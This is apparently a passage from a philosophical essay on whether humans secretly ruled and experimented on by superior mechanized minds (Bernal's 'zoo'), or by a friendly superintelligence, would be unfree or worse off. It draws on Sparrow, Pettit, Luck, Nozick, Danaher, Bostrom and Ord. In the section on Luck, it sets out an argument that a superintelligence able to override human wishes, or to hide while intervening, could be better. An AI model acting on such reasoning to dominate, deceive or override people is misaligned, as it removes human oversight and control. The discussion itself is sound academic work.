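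Finally, the machine's makers might guarantee that it would never want to harm us. Sparrow replies that it could still harm us if it wanted to, so we would be free only if it were unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit, or that a machine with one would count as an agent. This is his least convincing step, and he admits that the case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. If the machine will certainly never want to harm us, it is hard to see why we should lose our freedom because of what would happen if it did.

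### What difference ignorance makes

Bernal's keepers easily meet all three conditions. They manage the planet, answer to nobody on it, and can affect almost anything its people decide to do. They are also worse than Sparrow's friendly machine, which might never use its power. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, counts misrepresenting people's options as interference, along with removing or penalizing those options. So when a woman in the zoo chooses the priesthood over astronomy, her keepers have interfered with her, even if they never touch her, because they misdescribed both careers to her.

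This point also helps answer philosophers who think that unused power does no harm. Moen describes a view, associated with Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, on which people are free to do something as long as nobody prevents them. Even on that view, old mankind would be unfree in some ways. By hiding, the keepers prevent people in the zoo from refusing to take part in an experiment or asking to see the results.

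Pettit thinks a power can dominate people who don't know about it. If someone learns afterwards that another person could have interfered with them at will, they discover that they were unfree at the time. The dominating party does have to know that it has this power, as Bernal's keepers do.

Pettit is answering Niko Kolodny, who thinks people object chiefly to inferiority, meaning having somebody else set above them. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, inferiority exists only between individuals who have a real relationship and are aware of the difference in power, so nobody can be inferior to a collective body. Old mankind has no relationship with its keepers that it knows of, and many of the keepers are compound minds, which may or may not count as individuals. The objection to inferiority would therefore weaken as the deception improved. Kolodny allows that being subject to an alien power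 may also be objectionable, so he needn't approve of the zoo. But Pettit's theory explains much more directly why people still have a master even when he is hidden from them.

The keepers might restrain themselves, for example through an ethics committee that strictly limits famines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* distinguishes two accounts of what makes power non-arbitrary. On one, effective rules that everyone concerned knows must control it, and on the other, the people concerned must control it themselves. The committee wouldn't make the keepers' power non-arbitrary on either account, because old mankind doesn't know the rules and has no say in them.

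It also fails Pettit's demand that people be able to contest what the powerful do, in the courts, in the press or on the streets. People can't contest a decision if they don't know that anyone made it. Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" for governments, under which citizens who lose by a decision should have reason to think it was bad luck and not the work of a hostile or indifferent will. People in the zoo would put every loss down to bad luck. They would blame the weather for a ruined harvest even if the keepers had ruined it to see how a city coped.

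Pettit's best-known test is the eyeball test, in which free people can look one another in the eye without any good reason for fear or deference based on the other's power to interfere. Members of old mankind might do this with each other better than any society in history, since nobody would have to please an employer in order to eat. But they can't look their keepers in the eye at all. Sparrow treats the test as showing whether people feel dominated, and therefore whether they are, because he assumes that people usually understand their own relationships. That assumption fails in the zoo, where people have many good reasons for fear that they don't know about. Pettit's wording is safer here because it depends on whether such reasons exist.

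Ignorance does spare old mankind one of the harms that Sparrow describes. People who knew they were pets would pander to their owners, and would struggle to make plans because they would be wondering how the owners might react.

### The same complaint about a free Earth

Under Pettit's theory, old mankind would be dominated in Bernal's gentlest outcome as well as in the zoo. Suppose the mechanizers told everyone the truth, left for good and promised never to interfere. They could still come back, or send an asteroid, so old mankind's "undisputed possession" of the Earth would depend on their goodwill.

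Pettit can still say that the zoo is worse, because he thinks domination comes in degrees. The degree depends partly on how easily and safely the stronger party could interfere, and on how willing it would be to do so. Interference would be slow and difficult for mechanizers who had gone to another star, but routine for zookeepers.

The domination would be hard to reduce any further. The republican remedy is to reduce the master's power rather than to make him kinder, for example by giving wives the right to divorce or workers the right to form a union. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that this remedy "loses its target" when the domination comes from a gap in ability rather than from the design of an institution. Old mankind could close the gap by mechanizing, but then it would no longer be old mankind. Its other option would be to stop the mechanizers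 before they began.

A republican should hesitate to ban the operation. Pettit distinguishes between an agent that already has the power to interfere and the possibility that one could later gain it. Before the surgery, the future keepers dominate nobody. A majority that banned it would be interfering with what people do to their own bodies to prevent a domination that might never happen. The ban might still be right, but it would need a better argument than an objection to domination.

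### Hoping that God does not exist

In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), Morgan Luck of Charles Sturt University in Australia doubts that domination by a friendly superintelligence would be so bad. Luck agrees with Sparrow that the question matters, because if even the best result of building a superintelligence is bad, nobody needs to work out the odds of the other results. Luck compares building one in that case to boarding a plane when the best one can hope for is a hijacking that everybody survives.

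Luck sets out Sparrow's argument in steps. We should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us, so we should not want one to exist. Luck then replaces the superintelligence with God. To avoid relying on any one religion, he uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of a being who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good.

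Sparrow's points all apply to God as well. A perfectly good God who interfered only for our benefit would still be a benevolent dictator. He might consult us, but we could never overthrow him, and we could hardly look him in the eye as an equal. If Sparrow's argument works, everyone, including believers, should hope that God does not exist. The point about agency, however, counts against Sparrow. Believers think that God is an agent even though he is unable to want to do wrong, so perhaps a machine that was unable to want to harm us could also be an agent.

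Some people already hope there is no God, as the philosopher Thomas Nagel said he did in *The Last Word* (1997). But many others would find it absurd to conclude that we should hope for this. Luck suggests that they reject the argument's first premise, that we should want to be free, or at least deny that we should want unlimited freedom.

Luck imagines a humanity that becomes decadent with the help of its machines and decides to attack every alien civilization that might threaten its luxuries. In one future, the superintelligence can't act against human interests, and people go on to destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the superintelligence is able to act against those interests and stops the attacks. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, although its people live under a power they can't control. He concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, which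 is as much freedom as we can have while something can still stop us when it would be right to.

Luck cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that taking all arbitrary power away from parents would deprive children of intimacy and good care, so the aim should be to bring them up with as little domination as possible. Luck doesn't claim that adults are like children. A good answer to arguments of this kind, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that family life can be valuable as a whole even if the arbitrary power in it is not, and that legal rights for children improved family life by reducing that power. By the same reasoning, a good guardian might be worth having, but one that did the same good with less arbitrary power would be better.

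Luck's reply weakens Sparrow's claim that domination alone would make a friendly superintelligence disastrous, because it makes domination a harm that benefits might outweigh. Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become pets.

But Luck adds a condition in his final pages. The dominating party has to be the right kind of agent, one that leaves people as much freedom as it can and interferes only when that is the right thing to do. He isn't confident that a superintelligence would meet this condition, and Bernal's keepers clearly don't. Luck's machine intervenes to prevent an atrocity against somebody else, whereas old mankind threatens nobody and its keepers interfere to learn something. They could say that their discoveries will prevent greater harm one day, but that would justify only the experiments necessary to prevent it, not keeping a whole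 planet "merely" for research.

Concealment is harder to judge. A guardian might hide to leave people freer, since those who knew about it would spend their lives trying to please it. Theologians have long given a similar reason why God doesn't show himself more plainly. Luck's argument could therefore support a hidden protector that prevented catastrophes and otherwise left people alone, but not one that hid to keep people's awareness of it from affecting its data.

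Luck mentions the God of the Old Testament but sets him aside in favour of Swinburne's God, who is less like Bernal's keepers. In the Book of Job, the Old Testament God lets Job lose his children, wealth and health to test whether he will remain pious, and never tells him the reason. Job is the subject of an experiment without knowing it. Hoping that this God does not exist seems fairly reasonable, especially given the deaths of Job's children.

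### The experience machine

Deception might be a loss even if nobody dominated anyone. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asks whether anything matters to people besides how their lives feel from the inside. He imagines neuropsychologists who can give a customer any experience by stimulating his brain. The customer floats in a tank with electrodes attached, believing that he is writing a great novel or making a friend. He chooses his experiences in advance, and if he can't think of enough good ones, he can pick from those that businesses have found by researching other people's lives.

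Nozick thinks we would not plug into the experience machine. He says we want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and a body in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, we want contact with a reality that other people haven't made up. Kraut (2024) sums up the objection by saying that people in the machine would be passive consumers of experience.

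The zoo fares quite well here, because people in it really do write novels and have real friends, and someone who pulls a child out of a river has actually been brave. They are wrong about the background to their lives, including who runs the planet and why some things happen. This might make little difference to what anybody achieved if the keepers only watched, but it would make much more if they often intervened. A reformer might spend thirty years campaigning for a law, which then passes because the keepers want to see its effects. She really did work hard, but she hasn't changed her country in the way she believes.

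In one standard reply to Nozick, *A Closer Look at Nozick's Experience Machine* (The Philosopher, 2015) suggests that a better test of hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter to how well a life goes, would be a case in which the person's choices affect others. The zoo is such a case, because its people can help and hurt one another. Another standard reply is that wanting something doesn't make it good for you. People may want contact with reality as they want their team to win, without being better off when they get it.

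A third reply is that people may prefer the life they are used to. In a study published in 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along and could now go back to their real lives. When he told them nothing about those lives, roughly half chose to stay. His scenario is much closer to old mankind's position than Nozick's is, although the keepers never offer old mankind the choice. The result suggests that some of the reluctance to plug in is attachment to the familiar. But about half the students were willing to give up the life they knew for one they knew nothing about, so many people do seem to care whether their lives are real.

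### By the lights of those who live it

Someone could accept all these arguments and still ask who is worse off. Imagine two planets with the same people, who eat the same dinners and marry the same partners. Silent observers watch one planet but never act, so the people there could never notice any difference in their lives. Calling them unfortunate seems to mean judging their lives by a philosopher's standards instead of their own.

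Most people have never had much power. In 1929 hundreds of millions lived under colonial rule, and even in a democracy, one voter among fifty million will almost certainly never decide an election. We may think those arrangements were unjust, but we don't conclude that everyone who lived under them had a bad life. Bernal's old mankind has no hunger or war, which is probably worth more to an ordinary family than any vote has ever been.

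Freedom from domination doesn't guarantee a good life either. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a community that regulates every detail of its members' lives, but always under fair rules that everybody knows. Nobody there has a master, but hardly anyone would want to live there, and a sensible person might well prefer the zoo.

This is a strong case, and it shows that life in the zoo could be better than most lives people have actually lived. But a life can go well by the standards of the person living it in two senses: it can feel good, or it can give the person what they want. Old mankind lacks nothing in the first sense but may lack a good deal in the second. People want their husbands and wives to be faithful, not just to seem so, and a scientist wants her theory to be true. Such wishes can fail without anyone finding out. Most people in the zoo would surely object to the experiments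 if they knew about them, so in the second sense their lives go badly by their own standards.

The keepers could bring people up not to care about having no power. A defender of the welfare view then has to decide whether satisfaction counts when somebody else has engineered it. L. W. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), argues that people's own satisfaction determines how well their lives go, provided that it is informed and autonomous, and in the zoo it might be neither. Someone who drops that requirement can still call old mankind happy, but would have to say the same of any population kept satisfied by drugs.

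The welfare view also supports two complaints against the zoo that don't depend on a theory of freedom. The first is that some of the experiments would hurt people. The second is that the keepers know how to keep a brain alive for three hundred years, while people on Earth die at eighty, or at forty, without learning that they could have lived longer. Many would refuse to have their brains kept alive in a cylinder, but a dying parent with young children might accept.

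### A welcome obsolescence

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the Irish legal philosopher John Danaher argues that people could be glad to become obsolete, in the sense that machines would do what people used to do. He would welcome the end of paid work because it takes over people's lives and makes many of them miserable. He also shares Pettit's complaint that employers dominate their workers. A boss who can dismiss people at will has power over them even if he treats them well, so a worker who loses the job to a machine but keeps the income may end up freer.

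Danaher is more worried about machines taking over the rest of life. He fears people would lose the connection between their efforts and what happens in the world, stop understanding the world, and become passive. He considers two ways to avoid this that closely resemble Bernal's two human types. In what he calls the Cyborg Utopia, people merge with machines to remain the cleverest beings. In the Virtual Utopia, they give up that position and devote themselves to games, crafts and invented worlds in which nothing very serious is at stake. Danaher sees the appeal of the first but prefers the second, which puts him closer to the humanizers.

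His model is Bernard Suits, who argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that people in a perfect world would have nothing left to do except play games. Chess suggests that such a life needn't be bleak. Computers have beaten the best human players for decades, but people still study the game, improve at it and make friends over it, and unlike people in Nozick's experience machine, they are really doing these things.

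Chess players also know that they are playing, and can stop. Danaher wants people to be able to choose among many worlds and move between them, whereas old mankind has only one world and cannot leave it. His argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a life must be useful to be worth living, but a weaker answer to Sparrow, because the players would still depend on whatever runs the world in which the games take place.

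### Whose potential counts

Writers on the long-term future usually ask what humanity as a whole would lose, not just old mankind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Neither definition requires anybody to suffer or die early, so a contented population could be living through an existential catastrophe.

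Bostrom counts permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops its technology as far as it could, as a form of existential catastrophe. Bernal's old mankind, taken by itself, seems to be an example. Ord's existential catastrophes include futures that most people might want, such as a world that gives up technological progress for good, which is roughly what Bernal's humanizers would have chosen.

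But the verdict depends on whether old mankind's mechanized relatives count too. They clearly do under Bostrom's definition, since they are intelligent and come from Earth. Ord says that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to, which would cover mechanized men and probably compound minds. If they flourish among the stars, neither definition makes Bernal's future a catastrophe. It might be close to the best outcome available, with old mankind living in a sort of nature reserve.

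Suppose that 1.8 billion people stay on Earth as old mankind while 200 million leave, and that the emigrants' numbers then double twenty times. The emigrants would then number about 210 trillion, and old mankind would be less than one part in 100,000 of the total population. Even if old mankind's lives lost all their value, this would hardly be a drastic loss of the total potential.

Someone who thinks humanity means beings with human bodies and feelings would reach the opposite conclusion. On that view, human history ends when the mechanizers leave behind a population that will never do anything new. Nothing the mechanizers did in space would make up for this, because they would no longer be human.

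Another danger is that the mechanizers matter at first but later lose what made them valuable. Ord's list of futures that people might mistakenly want includes one in which they replace themselves with something worth much less, such as machines that can't feel. Bernal was neutral about whether consciousness would survive in the end. If consciousness vanished among the mechanizers in space while old mankind stood still on Earth, both branches of humanity would have failed, in different ways.

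Bostrom's definition refers to desirable development, so the keepers' behavior could matter. A civilization that deceives and experiments on its own relatives for a million years may have gone wrong morally, however much it has discovered. But the deception would make little difference unless it reflected on the whole civilization. If a few research stations ran the zoo and trillions of other minds lived decently, the overall outcome would still look excellent.

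This is a reason not to use either definition to decide whether old mankind has grounds for complaint. The definitions were meant for comparing the largest possible losses, and a wrong done to two billion people can be enormous without being among them. Once the mechanizers count and are doing well, the outcome would be classified almost the same way under either definition whether the keepers freed old mankind, kept it in the zoo or let it die out.
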